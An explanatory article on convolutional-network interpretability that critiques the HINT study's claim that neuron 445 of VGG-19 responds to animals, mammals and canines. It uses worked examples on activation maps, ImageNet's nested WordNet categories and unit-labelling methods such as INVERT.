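# Does a single unit of an image network respond to a semantic category? Activation maps on animal, mammal and canine images

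## What are a channel, an activation map and a set of nested categories?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new grids from the ones before it. These networks became the standard tool for image recognition after one of them won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. A large network has thousands of numbered parts, and training adjusts their weights automatically until the network's answers are mostly right, without anyone assigning a part its role. Yet a single part sometimes seems to respond to a concept. Neuron 445 of the network VGG-19, for instance, has become a published example for animals, mammals and canines. Such a part may really respond to the category "animal", or it may respond to fur, to dogs, or to something for which there is no word. To tell these possibilities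 apart, one has to know what the part computes and where the categories come from.

### One filter, one channel

A convolutional layer applies a filter (or kernel), a small grid of weights, to its input. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, the filter slides across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. These sums, arranged by filter position, form a new grid.

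Take a patch of 5 by 5 pixels that is dark (0) except for a bright vertical line (1) that starts halfway down, and a 3 by 3 filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right:

```
patch           filter        sums          after ReLU

0 0 0 0 0       -1  0  1      1  0 -1       1  0  0
0 0 0 0 0       -1  0  1      2  0 -2       2  0  0
0 0 1 0 0       -1  0  1      3  0 -3       3  0  0
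0 0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
```

In the top left position, the filter covers one bright pixel, which lies under a weight of 1, so the sum is 1. In the bottom left position, it covers three bright pixels, and the sum is 3. The filter fits into the patch in 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 positions across and 3 down, so a 5 by 5 patch gives a 3 by 3 result. Many networks add a border of zeros around the patch, which would keep the result at 5 by 5. This filter responds to a change from dark to bright, going from left to right.

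The last step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets every negative value to zero. The −3 at the bottom right also marked an edge, from bright to dark, and the ReLU removes it. In a trained network, the lost information can be stranger. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* shows a unit of the network Inception V1 whose value is highest for wheels and negative for something that seems to have eyes. The ReLU sets those negative values to zero, so the unit's output does not show the response to the eyes.

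Real filters have more slices than the one above. A colour picture consists of three grids, for red, green and blue, so a filter in the first layer has three slices, one for each grid, and their results are added to give a single grid. Deeper in the network, a filter may take 512 grids as input. A 3 by 3 filter then has 4,608 weights but still produces one grid. A layer holds many filters, and the output of each is one channel. The grid of values that a channel gives for one image is its activation map for that image.

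Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, note that most of the papers they discuss call the whole filter with its map a "neuron", whereas some researchers keep that word for a single position within the map. *Learned Features* uses "activation map" as another name for the channel. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, use it for a coarse map made by covering up parts of a picture and measuring how much a chosen response changes. Here, "unit" means either one numbered channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer, the type of layer that usually comes last. A neuron in a fully connected layer weighs all its inputs once, without sliding across them, and gives one number, so it has no map. In Feucht and Bau's toy example, a neuron with weights 0.34,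 −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and its output is 0.666.

### What a position on the map can tell

Each value on an activation map corresponds to a place in the picture, and the region of the picture that can influence the value is its receptive field. With 3 by 3 filters, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 by 5 in the second and 7 by 7 in the third. It grows because each filter after the first layer covers nine values from the previous layer, whose own receptive fields overlap. Pooling makes it grow faster. A pooling step shrinks a map by replacing each small block of values, often 2 by 2, with the largest value or the average. With one 2 by 2 pooling step between the first two layers, the receptive field in the second layer is 8 by 8 pixels instead of 5 by 5.

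The receptive field grows with each layer. VGG-19 has sixteen convolutional layers, all with 3 by 3 filters, and four pooling steps before the last convolutional layer. By the same arithmetic, the receptive field at that last layer is 252 pixels wide, and the input pictures are only 224 pixels wide. A value near the middle of that layer's map can therefore depend on any pixel in the picture.

Papers usually present a unit with heat maps. To draw one, a researcher enlarges the activation map to the size of the picture and lays it on top in colour, using, say, red for high values. If the map has 14 by 14 values and the picture has 224 by 224 pixels, each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The red area is a rough guide to what the unit responds to. But each value depends on a receptive field far larger than its block, so a red spot on a dog's face could partly reflect the body, the grass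 or the lead. The colours can also mislead if the researcher sets the scale separately for each picture, because every picture then has a red spot, even if the unit barely responds to it.

*Learned Features* describes a stricter version from Network Dissection, a method that Bau, Zhou and colleagues published in 2017. This method sets one threshold for each unit, which only 0.5% of the unit's values across the whole image collection exceed, and marks the places that reach it. An image with no strong response therefore stays blank.

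### From a map to one number

Comparing thousands of pictures by eye is hopeless, so researchers reduce each activation map to a single number, the image score. Usually they take either the maximum of the map or its mean, and the choice can reverse a result. Here are two maps that one unit might give for two pictures:

```
picture A       picture B

0  0  0         2  3  2
0  9  0         3  4  3
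0  0  0         2  3  2
```

Picture A's activation map has a higher maximum than picture B's (9 versus 4) but a lower mean (1 versus 2.67). A could show a small animal far off in a field, and B a carpet that looks faintly like fur across the whole image.

The maximum shows whether the unit responded strongly anywhere, but a single stray value can determine it. The mean depends on both the strength of the response and the size of the object. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) found that the object fills 35.8% of the image in the average category of the challenge. Suppose a unit gives 6 everywhere on the object and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is about 2.1 for an object of that size and 0.6 for one that fills a tenth of the image, while its maximum is 6 in both cases. So a unit could have a higher mean for one category than another merely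 because photographers stand closer to the objects in that category.

The mean also depends on whether one takes it before or after the ReLU. In the worked example above, the mean is 0 before the ReLU, because the positive and negative edges cancel, and 0.67 after it. The maximum is 3 either way.

### Where "mammal" comes from

The pictures in these studies mostly come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. But people usually use the name for the smaller set from the yearly challenge, which has kept the same 1,000 classes since 2012. That set has 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, and another 50 validation images per class for testing. Each image has exactly one label.

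The labels are nouns from WordNet (Miller, 1995), a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms and links these sets by relations, including "is a kind of". That relation is transitive: if a husky is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of canine, then a husky is a kind of canine. A noun usually has only one direct parent, so these links form something close to a tree. Deng (2009), which introduced ImageNet, gives one branch as an example: mammal, placental, carnivore, canine, dog, working dog, husky.

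Russakovsky and colleagues chose the 1,000 challenge classes so that none is an ancestor of another. Because "Siberian husky" is a class, its ancestors "dog", "canine" and "mammal" are not. Building a set of mammal pictures therefore requires looking up each class in WordNet and checking whether "mammal" is among its ancestors. The look-up is mechanical because ImageNet's *browse synsets* page lists every class with its WordNet number (n02119789 is the kit fox). *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) automates the search for ancestors. It collects all the ancestors of each class, checks them against 55 broad concepts such as "plant" and "vehicle", and labels every image in the class with the concepts that match.

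Sets built this way are nested, so every canine picture is also in the mammal set, and every mammal picture is also in the animal set. The counts below follow the numbering in WekaDeeplearning4j's *IMAGENET 1000 Class List*, which starts at 0. Each class contributes 50 images to the image counts.

| Category | Class numbers | Classes | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0–397 | 398 | 19,900 |
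| Mammal | 101–106, 147–299, 330–388 | 218 | 10,900 |
| Canine | 151–280 | 130 | 6,500 |
| Dog | 151–268 | 118 | 5,900 |

*Bugs in the Data* (2022), a study of the wildlife in ImageNet, also counts 398 animal classes. It lists 93 as wild mammals and 127 as domestic breeds. Two of the breeds, the cock and the hen, are birds, which leaves 218 mammals. *L-WISE* (2024), which tested how well people tell ImageNet's animals apart, uses the same range of 118 classes for dogs. Russakovsky and colleagues report 120 dog breeds, but the list itself has 118. Their figure may come from a separate 2012 dog-breed contest, which had 120.

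For the 2012 challenge, the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. As a result, well over half of the mammal classes are canines. This imbalance matters a good deal for comparisons of a unit's response across the nested sets.

One of the 130 canines, the hyena, is not biologically a canine. It is listed under "canine" in WordNet's *hyaena, hyena* entry, although hyenas are more closely related to cats than to dogs, according to Merriam-Webster's *hyena* entry. A single class has little effect on an average, but this one shows that the category is a dictionary's grouping, which mostly follows biology and sometimes follows resemblance.

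The narrow labels also have problems. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of "weasel", whose WordNet definition is loose enough to include the mink, the polecat and the black-footed ferret, which are all separate classes. This is mostly harmless for the nested sets, since a ferret labelled "weasel" is still a mammal. The rule of one label per image is a bigger problem, because a photograph labelled "bow tie" counts as a non-animal whatever else is in it. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) notes that people appear in many ImageNet pictures, although very few classes are about people. The non-mammal set therefore contains many images of humans, who are mammals.

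### Training supplies only the narrow labels

During training the network gives each picture 1,000 probabilities, one per class. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, which depends only on *p*, the probability given to the correct class. If a picture of a Siberian husky gets a probability of 0.2 for "Siberian husky", the penalty is 1.61, whether the remaining 0.8 went to "malamute" or to "airliner". The procedure doesn't use the words "dog", "mammal" and "animal", or the WordNet tree. Alsallakh and colleagues were surprised to find that none of the classifiers they examined had been trained with the hierarchy.

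The networks' mistakes still follow the hierarchy. When Alsallakh and colleagues sorted the classes by which ones the networks confused, more than 98% of the errors fell within two blocks, one of natural things such as animals and plants and one of artefacts. If errors were random, about half would be between the blocks. The researchers also found that early layers could separate broad groups of classes quite well after a little training, while later layers needed much longer to separate single classes. This is probably because a filter for fur or eyes helps recognize many animal classes, so training on narrow labels reinforces it repeatedly.

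*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2022) found a similar order from layer to layer. Doimo treated each picture as a point whose coordinates are the values in one layer, and looked for clusters of points. In ResNet152, a network with 152 layers, the points formed a single cluster at layer 34. By layer 97 there were two clusters, animals and objects, and clusters for the final classes appeared only around layer 140. So a network can develop a distinction between animals and other things without ever receiving the label "animal". However, each point combines all the values in a layer, and a layer can separate animals from objects even if no single channel does.

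## What does neuron 445 of VGG-19 do on images of animals, mammals and canines?

In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) of the University of Hong Kong asked whether a network trained only on narrow labels such as "Siberian husky" also develops units for broader categories. Earlier methods for matching units with concepts treated "dog" and "cat" as unrelated labels, so they could not find a unit that responds to both as mammals. HINT (Hierarchical Neuron Concept Explainer) takes its categories from the WordNet tree and gives every unit a score for every category. Of the 512 units in one layer of VGG-19, neuron 445 scored highest for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to "canine". The researchers then published its activation maps on animal, mammal and canine photographs.

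The claim about unit 445 is therefore based mainly on a ranking, which the maps illustrate. The meaning of the ranking depends on how HINT computes the score.

### Where unit 445 sits

Unit 445 is in the layer features.30, named by its index in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg* builds VGG-19 as a list of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling steps, numbered from 0, and number 30 is the fourteenth convolutional layer. Unit 445 produces a 14 by 14 map of values, each with a receptive field 188 pixels wide, which covers most of the picture. PyTorch reports that VGG-19's first guess is right for 72.4% of ImageNet pictures, which is decent by the standards of its time.

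Unit numbers run from 1 to 512 in the study's overview figure but start at 0 in PyTorch, so "neuron 445" could be either of two neighbouring channels.

### How HINT scores a unit

HINT picks out the parts of each photograph that matter for a category, trains a classifier to distinguish those parts from others, and then calculates how much each unit contributes to the classifier.

Given a photograph of a husky, HINT computes how much the network's score for "Siberian husky" would change if one unit's value at one position on the 14 by 14 grid were slightly higher. It does this for each of the 512 units at every position. To steady the results, it repeats the calculation with random noise added to the photograph and takes the average, a technique called SmoothGrad. HINT then combines the 512 numbers at each position into one by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. It rescales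 these combined numbers to run from 0 to 1 and counts every position with at least 0.5 as a "responsible region" and the rest as background.

VGG-19 has no output for "mammal" or "animal", so HINT uses the score for a specific class, such as husky or hen. The regions it collects for "animal" are therefore the ones that mattered for recognising a husky as a husky, or a hen as a hen. If snow helps the network recognise huskies, the animal regions could include a patch of snow.

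HINT then trains one linear classifier for each category *e*:

```
L_e(r) = σ(α · r)
```

Here *r* is the list of the 512 units' values at one position, and α is a list of 512 weights. The classifier multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products, and the function σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A result near 1 means that the position probably belongs to the category. Training adjusts the weights until the classifier separates the category's regions from the background and from regions of other categories. Taken literally, this would train the "mammal" classifier to reject canine regions, even though canines are mammals. The researchers presumably left such regions out, but they do not explain this in the paper.

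Wang and colleagues reject using each unit's weight as the measure of its contribution because this treats the units as independent. If two units respond to fur in the same way, training may give one of them nearly all the weight, and the other would look useless.

They use the Shapley value instead. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To find one player's share, one adds that player to many random groups of the others and averages how much the winnings change. In HINT, the players are the units and the winnings are the classifier's confidence:

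```
            Σ_r | Σ_i ( L_e⟨S∪d⟩(r) − L_e⟨S⟩(r) ) |
φ(d, e)  =  ---------------------------------------
                            M · N
```

- φ(d, e) is the score of unit *d* for category *e*.
- *S* is a random group of the other units, and S∪d is the same group with unit *d* added.
- The angle brackets mean that the units inside them keep their real values while all other units get random ones. HINT retrains the classifier each time.
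- *M* is the number of random groups, and *i* counts through them.
- *r* runs over all the positions collected from all categories and from the background. *N* is the number of these positions.
- The vertical bars stand for the absolute value, which drops a minus sign.

Suppose HINT draws two groups. At one position, adding unit *d* raises the confidence from 0.5 to 0.7 with one group and from 0.6 to 0.7 with the other, an average increase of 0.15. The unit's score is the mean of these averages over all positions.

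### Which units scored highest

Wang and colleagues looked at the ten highest-scoring units for each category. Unit 445 ranked first in four categories, which they take as a sign that it captures both general and species-specific features, neither of which is in the training labels. The four rankings are not independent findings, because the categories are nested.

Unit 445 also contributes to "bird". Unit 199 contributes to both "mammal" and "bird", and units 322 and 347 contribute to both "reptile" and "bird". The researchers attribute this overlap to similar body shapes. "Mammal" would therefore be too narrow a name for unit 445. "Vertebrate" or "animal" would fit better, as would "eyes" or "head".

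Unit 199 contributes strongly to both "bird" and "car". The bird classifier responded to the wheels in photographs of cars.

Wang and colleagues also tested at what depth the network can distinguish mammals from other things. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of regions marked "mammal" that are mammal regions) and recall (the share of mammal regions that the classifier finds). If both are 0.8, F1 is 0.8, and if either is close to 0, so is F1. The table gives their F1 scores and the share of the salient region that the mammal classifier covered on mammal photographs.

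| Layer of VGG-19 | F1 for "mammal" | Share of salient region covered |
|---|---|---|
| features.10 | 0.04 | 28.7% |
| features.14 | 0.11 | 35.1% |
| features.20 | 0.46 | 58.4% |
| features.25 | 0.66 | 67.8% |
| features.30 | about 0.8 | 76.4% |

This is good evidence that VGG-19 separates mammals from other things in its deeper layers, much as Doimo found for animals and objects in ResNet152. But the classifier combines many units, so its F1 of 0.8 doesn't measure how well unit 445 performs alone. A single unit could have a far lower F1 and still be the most useful of the 512.

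Wang and colleagues also ran the mammal classifier on pictures of things outside WordNet's mammal category. It covered 8.8% of the salient region on photographs of people and 3.6% on photographs of plants, against 76.4% on mammals. This is the closest the study comes to testing for false alarms, but the test is fairly easy, since birds and reptiles would be much harder to tell from mammals than plants are. The test is also somewhat circular, because the salient regions come from the network itself, by the same kind of calculation that produced the classifier's training data.

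### Does the ranking find useful units?

To check the scores, the researchers trained "animal" classifiers on only some of a layer's units, either the highest-scoring ones or random ones. They then used the classifiers to find birds in photographs from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 200 categories of birds. A photograph counted as a success if the predicted box and the correct box overlapped by more than half of the area they covered together. The first figure in each cell is for the top units and the second is for random units.

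| Share of units used | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6% / 56.2% | 60.2% / 4.7% | 49.0% / 14.2% |
| 20% | 65.2% / 58.4% | 67.1% / 35.9% | 55.8% / 34.2% |
| 40% | 61.3% / 60.5% | 77.3% / 68.6% | 52.8% / 48.1% |
| 80% | 64.8% / 61.5% | 80.2% / 76.5% | 56.2% / 53.0% |

The ranking clearly works in ResNet50 and Inception v3. In ResNet50, the top tenth of units locates the bird in 60.2% of the photographs, while a random tenth is almost useless. The result is much weaker for VGG16, the network in the table most similar to VGG-19. About 51 of the layer's 512 units, chosen at random, do nearly as well as the best 51.

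Wang and colleagues conclude from the VGG16 figures that only a few of its units are responsible for "animal", since adding more units barely helps. The results for random units count against this, because a random tenth would miss most of those few units and should do badly. It seems more likely that almost any handful of units in that layer holds enough information to find a bird, in which case a unit can rank first without being special.

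The test is also limited for all three networks because every photograph in the collection shows a bird. The classifier has to locate the animal but never has to determine whether one is present, so a unit that responds to any object in front of a plain background could do quite well.

The researchers ran one such comparison on features.30 of VGG-19. They trained classifiers for "whole" (WordNet's term for a broad class that includes animals, people and plants), "person", "animal" and "bird", using 20 units for each, and applied them to everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. Classifiers that used units chosen by Shapley value did better than those that used units chosen by weight or at random. This supports the ranking of the top 20 units as a group, but none of the experiments uses unit 445 alone or removes it.

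### A high score does not show what the unit responds to

The absolute value in the formula has an awkward consequence. HINT adds up how much a unit changes the classifier's confidence, whether the unit pushes it up or down. It also averages over all positions, including those on cars, plants and background. Here are three imaginary units and their effects on the mammal classifier at four positions:

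```
The unit is active ...        dog    cat    car    lorry    score

on fur                       +0.4   +0.4    0      0        0.2
on wheels                     0      0     -0.4   -0.4      0.2
everywhere but on mammals    +0.4   +0.4    0      0        0.2
```

All three units get the same score for "mammal". The wheel unit gets it because the classifier uses its activation as evidence against "mammal". The unit in the last row is inactive on dogs and cats, but the classifier has learned to give it a negative weight, so its inactivity counts in favour of "mammal". Removing the absolute value from the formula would distinguish the wheel unit from the fur unit, but the last unit would still get the same score as the fur unit.

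Wang and colleagues point out that a unit that is useless alone can have a high Shapley value if it is useful in combination with other units. Suppose one unit responds to both fur and carpets, and another only to carpets. A classifier can subtract the second unit's activation from the first's to get a clean signal for fur. The carpet unit would then have a high Shapley value for "mammal", although it never responds to mammals.

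Unit 445's first-place rankings therefore show that it has a large influence on the classifiers for four categories. Its values most likely differ between animals and other things, since that is the simplest way to have such an influence. But the score doesn't show the size or direction of the difference. Summaries can easily omit this limitation. For example, *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes the units with the highest scores as "responsible for a concept".

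The absolute value also breaks a property the researchers claim for their score. With ordinary Shapley values, all the units' contributions add up to the difference between the classifier's actual confidence and its expected confidence. If one unit adds 0.4 and another takes away 0.3, the total is 0.1, but with absolute values it is 0.7. We can still use HINT's scores to rank units, but we can't read them as shares of the difference in confidence.

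For the same reason, it means little that a unit contributes at all. In a layer of Inception v3 with 768 units, Wang and colleagues found scores above zero for 711 units on "animal", 615 on "person" and 387 on "plant". They suggest that "plant" has fewer because ImageNet contains few plants. Under the printed formula, however, no score can be below zero, and the random draws should leave almost every unit with at least a little influence, so it's odd that 381 units have exactly zero for "plant". Perhaps the researchers' program rounded small values, or kept the minus signs after all. Either way, contributing to "animal" doesn't set a unit apart when 93% of the units do.

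### Unit 199 and the car wheels

Unit 199 shows that the problem of direction is real. Wang and colleagues, who include its maps in the study's supplement, write that the unit activates on the heads of birds while "deactivating the wheels of car", and conclude that it can detect both birds and cars. But these are opposite responses. The unit may help a classifier recognise cars, but its map alone doesn't justify calling it a car detector.

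The maps are also hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation that the bird classifier responds to wheels because birds and cars share units. If unit 199 has high activation on birds, the bird classifier presumably gives it a positive weight, so low values on wheels would count against "bird", and the response to wheels would have to come from other units.

The meaning of "deactivating" depends on whether the maps contain negative values. A printed list of VGG-19's layers in the forum thread *Pre trained VGG 19 maxpool layer output* has a convolution at number 30 and the ReLU at number 31, so features.30 is the output before the ReLU and can contain negative values. But PyTorch's VGG networks save memory by letting the ReLU overwrite the previous layer's output, so the negative values may be replaced with zeros before anyone reads them. In another forum thread, *Pretrained VGG*, a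 user read such a layer and found that all its negative values had already become zero. The HINT paper does not explain how the researchers read out their maps.

Keeping the negative values would also affect the score. HINT's classifiers could use the difference between −5 on a wheel and 0 on a wall, but VGG-19 cannot use it because the ReLU turns both values into 0 before the next layer receives them. The unit's score would then reflect information that the network discards.

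### What the maps of unit 445 show

An activation map shows directly where a unit's values are high, which the score does not. Wang and colleagues published three sets of maps for unit 445, one each on photographs of animals, mammals and canines. These maps are evidence that the unit is active on pictures from all three categories. Together with the first places in the ranking, they make it plausible that unit 445 responds to something that many animals have in common.

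These maps are weak evidence for anything more specific. The researchers do not state how they chose the photographs or whether all the maps use the same colour scale. The three sets also overlap, since a photograph of a dog would fit in any of them. The supplement has no maps of unit 445 on pictures without animals; its only maps on such pictures are of unit 199 on cars. The researchers also do not report how many animal photographs activate unit 445, or how many other photographs do. A unit that is active on 90% of animal photographs would be far more selective for animals if it were active on 5% of other photographs than if it were active on 85% of them.

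Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in another part of the study, where they used HINT to check networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The area highlighted for DenseNet161 covered 94.1% of the region that doctors had marked as diseased, compared with 22.2% for the next best network. But DenseNet161 had highlighted the entire picture, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may not have learned to recognise the disease at all. The same caution applies to a unit whose activation maps all come from images of animals.

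HINT also cannot handle concepts outside its tree of categories, as the researchers acknowledge. The tree contains kinds of things, such as "carnivore" and "bird", but has no entry for "fur", "snout" or "pair of eyes". If unit 445 responds to snouts, HINT can only report high scores for the categories whose members have snouts.

One of the study's own experiments suggests that this is a serious possibility. The researchers took 300 photographs of things other than birds and altered them slightly so that VGG-19 would classify them as birds. They then used the bird classifier to find the regions that had become bird-like, and most of these contained pointed shapes. A new classifier trained on these regions located real birds with 64.3% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the original bird classifier. Much of what HINT identifies as "bird" in this network may therefore be pointed shapes, such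 as beaks.

The missing test for unit 445 is to compute its image score for all of ImageNet's validation images. This would show how often the unit responds to animals and how often to everything else, and whether birds, lizards and insects activate it as strongly as dogs do. The network is public, and the test would take little compute.

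## What can nested image sets show about a unit, and what can they hide?

Because the canine, mammal and animal sets are nested, a unit that responds only to dogs will respond to some photographs in all three. Its activation maps could fill three galleries like the ones Wang and colleagues published for neuron 445. How badly this can mislead depends on the share of canines in the mammal and animal sets, which is large in ImageNet.

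### A broad set gives an average

Suppose a unit "fires" on an image when its image score is above some threshold. Its response rate on a set is the share of the set's images on which it fires. The mammal set consists of the canines and a difference set, the mammals that are not canines. The response rate on mammals is the average of the rates on these two parts, weighted by their sizes:

```
                 130 · rate(canines) + 88 · rate(other mammals)
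rate(mammals) = ------------------------------------------------
                                     218
```

The sizes here are numbers of classes, which works because every class has 50 validation images.

Suppose a unit fires on 90% of canine images and 5% of all other images. The mammal set has 130 canine classes and 88 others, so the unit's rate on mammals is (130 × 0.9 + 88 × 0.05) / 218, or 56%. The animal set adds another 180 classes at 5%, which lowers the rate to 33%. The rate on the 602 non-animal classes is 5%. The unit therefore fires on animals more than six times as often as on non-animals, although it responds to cats, birds and fish no more than to teapots.

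The table compares it with two other invented units. The fur unit fires on most mammals, but not on furless ones such as whales, and it sometimes fires on carpets and teddy bears. The animal unit fires on 90% of the images of each kind of animal.

| Image set | Classes | Dog unit | Fur unit | Animal unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| All mammals | 218 | 56% | 84% | 90% |
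| All animals | 398 | 33% | 51% | 90% |
| Mammals except canines | 88 | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Animals except mammals | 180 | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| Non-animals | 602 | 5% | 10% | 5% |

All three units fire equally often on canines, and all three fire far more often on mammals and animals than on non-animals. The difference sets distinguish them. The dog unit's firing rate drops to 5% on mammals that aren't canines, the fur unit's drops on animals that aren't mammals, and the animal unit's drops only on non-animals.

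A gallery of activation maps does not show this, because a researcher who picks animal photographs with strong responses will mostly pick canines. Canines appear in 90% of the animal images on which the dog unit fires.

Response rates on nested sets are much more useful than galleries, because anyone who knows the set sizes can calculate the rate on images outside the narrower set. For the dog unit, which fires on 55.7% of the 218 mammal images and 90% of the 130 canine images, (218 × 0.557 − 130 × 0.9) / 88 gives the 5% rate on other mammals. A high rate on the broad set is good evidence even without this calculation. If a unit fires on 90% of all animal images, it must fire on at least 85% of the non-canine ones, even if it fires on every canine.

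Precision is a worse guide, because it can only stay the same or rise as the category gets broader. The dog unit's precision is 73% for "canine", 76% for "mammal" and 81% for "animal", so choosing the label with the highest precision would name it an "animal" unit, even though it responds to dogs.

Images of non-animals matter as much as the other difference sets. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) proposed names for 64 units in a fully connected layer and confirmed a name if the unit was active on at least 80% of new images of the named thing. One unit with the confirmed name "snowy mountain" was active on 95% of new images of snowy mountains, but also on 52.57% of the images of other things.

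The fur unit is also plausible. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a unit of the network ViT-B/16 with cues such as "Short Dense Coat", whereas older labelling tools may label it only "Dog".

### Siblings as counterexamples

*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) tests a proposed name for a unit against the name's siblings, which are other categories under the same broader term. For "golden retriever", one sibling is the Pembroke corgi. Cars and cats are poor counterexamples because a unit for golden retrievers would not fire on them, and neither would a unit for corgis or for dogs in general.

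The procedure is automatic. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, generates a candidate name from photographs that strongly activate the unit. A second language model generates a broader term for that name and lists five siblings. An image generator then produces 50 pictures of the named thing and 50 of its siblings. Each picture of the named thing is paired with each sibling picture, and the score is the share of pairs in which the named thing activates the unit more. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

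Suppose the proposed name is "dog" and the siblings are cats and horses. The dog unit from the table would score about 0.93, while the animal unit would score about 0.5 because it fires on the siblings as often as on dogs. So the test detects a name that is too narrow.

The test is less reliable when the proposed name is too broad. If the name is "animal", the siblings might be plants and vehicles, and the dog unit's score depends on which animals the image generator produces. If it produces mostly dogs, the dog unit will be mistaken for an animal unit, which is the same problem that nested sets have.

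Hoang and colleagues tried their naming method on the first 100 output units of ResNet50, each of which has a known ImageNet class. They could interpret 99, compared with 11 for an earlier method, FALCON. But they accept broader terms as correct. Their method named the units for the great white shark, the tiger shark and the hammerhead "sharks", and the unit for the tench, a fish that anglers like to pose with, "people holding fish". The name "sharks" might well pass the sibling test, since a hammerhead unit is probably more active on any shark than on a ray.

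The language model also makes mistakes with the hierarchy. When prompted for a broader term for "red sedans", it tends to output "cars", which is too broad to yield "blue sedans" as a sibling category.

Sibling categories are hard counterexamples because networks use much of the same evidence for them. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, split a ResNet50's activity on beagle images into ten patterns, each spread across many units. They measured how much each pattern shifted the network's preference for "beagle" over "English foxhound". Several patterns that strongly raised the score for "beagle" also raised the score for "foxhound", so their effects partly cancelled. One pattern favoured the foxhound, though it came from beagle images. Removing the two patterns that mattered most for this choice also changed the network's preference for dogs over everything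 else. Evidence that seems specific to beagles in a comparison with random images may therefore apply to dogs in general.

### Building "animal" out of dogs and cats

In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu use photographs in which people have outlined and labeled the objects. The labels include "dog" and "cat" but not "animal", so they define the area for "animal" in a photograph as the combined area of everything that WordNet lists as a kind of animal. Applying this method to other categories expands the 672 labels to 1,177 concepts.

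They then compare each concept's area with the places where a unit is most active, using two measures. Recall is the share of the concept's area in which the unit is active. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the concept and the active region share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Counted in whole images instead of areas, the invented units would get these values:

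| | Recall, "canine" | Recall, "animal" | IoU, "canine" | IoU, "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog unit | 90% | 33% | 67% | 30% |
| Animal unit | 90% | 90% | 29% | 84% |

IoU labels both units correctly. Recall cannot distinguish "canine" from "animal" for the animal unit, because it is just the unit's response rate on each nested set.

Recall also favours narrow categories, because a broad category's recall is an average over its parts and can't be higher than the recall of its best part. For one unit of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, the best match by IoU was "house", followed by "shelter" and "building". By recall it was "bandstand", followed by "pavilion" and "shed". Massidda and Bacciu recommend recall because it reveals partial matches in units that respond to several unrelated things. That's a sensible reason, but the preference for narrow categories makes recall a bad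 way to choose between levels of a hierarchy.

A unit counts as a match for a concept if the IoU exceeds a threshold, and the thresholds are low (0.04 in one of the researchers' analyses). The dog unit would easily count as a match for "animal". Many units may therefore not respond to broad categories, even though more than half of the concepts that matched a unit in AlexNet were ones that the researchers had built from narrower labels.

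### Choosing among WordNet's broader terms

The method INVERT, from Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, makes the levels compete directly. It needs no outlines, only ImageNet's validation images and their class labels, plus 473 broader terms from WordNet. For each unit and each term, it computes the probability that a random image inside the category gives a higher image score than a random image outside it. This is the area under the curve, or AUC:

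```
           number of pairs (x outside c, y inside c) with f(x) < f(y)
AUC(c) =  ------------------------------------------------------------
                        number of all such pairs
```

Here *f* is the image score, by default the mean of the activation map, and *c* is the category. The category with the highest AUC becomes the unit's label.

We can estimate these values from the response rates in the first table alone if we assume that a unit's scores are in random order among the images on which it fires, and also among the images on which it doesn't. The AUC is then ½ + (*p* − *q*) / 2, where *p* is the response rate inside the category and *q* is the rate outside it.

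| | AUC, "canine" | AUC, "mammal" | AUC, "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog unit | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Fur unit | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Animal unit | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

INVERT would label the dog unit and the animal unit correctly because it compares the images in each category with all the images outside it. The animal unit's score for "canine", for example, drops whenever the unit fires on a cat. The fur unit would be labeled "mammal" by a narrow margin (0.870 against 0.867), since the list of categories doesn't include fur.

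Bykov and colleagues examined 50 random units in each of four networks and found that the highest AUC usually belonged to a single class rather than a broader category. Against the images outside a broad category, the category's AUC is the average of its classes' AUCs, so at least one class scores as high as the whole category. That class's own AUC also counts its sibling classes as negatives, but these are a small share of the total. For a canine class, they are 129 of the 999 other classes. Unless a unit responds almost equally to all canines, the canine class it responds to most strongly is therefore likely to have a higher AUC than canines as a whole.

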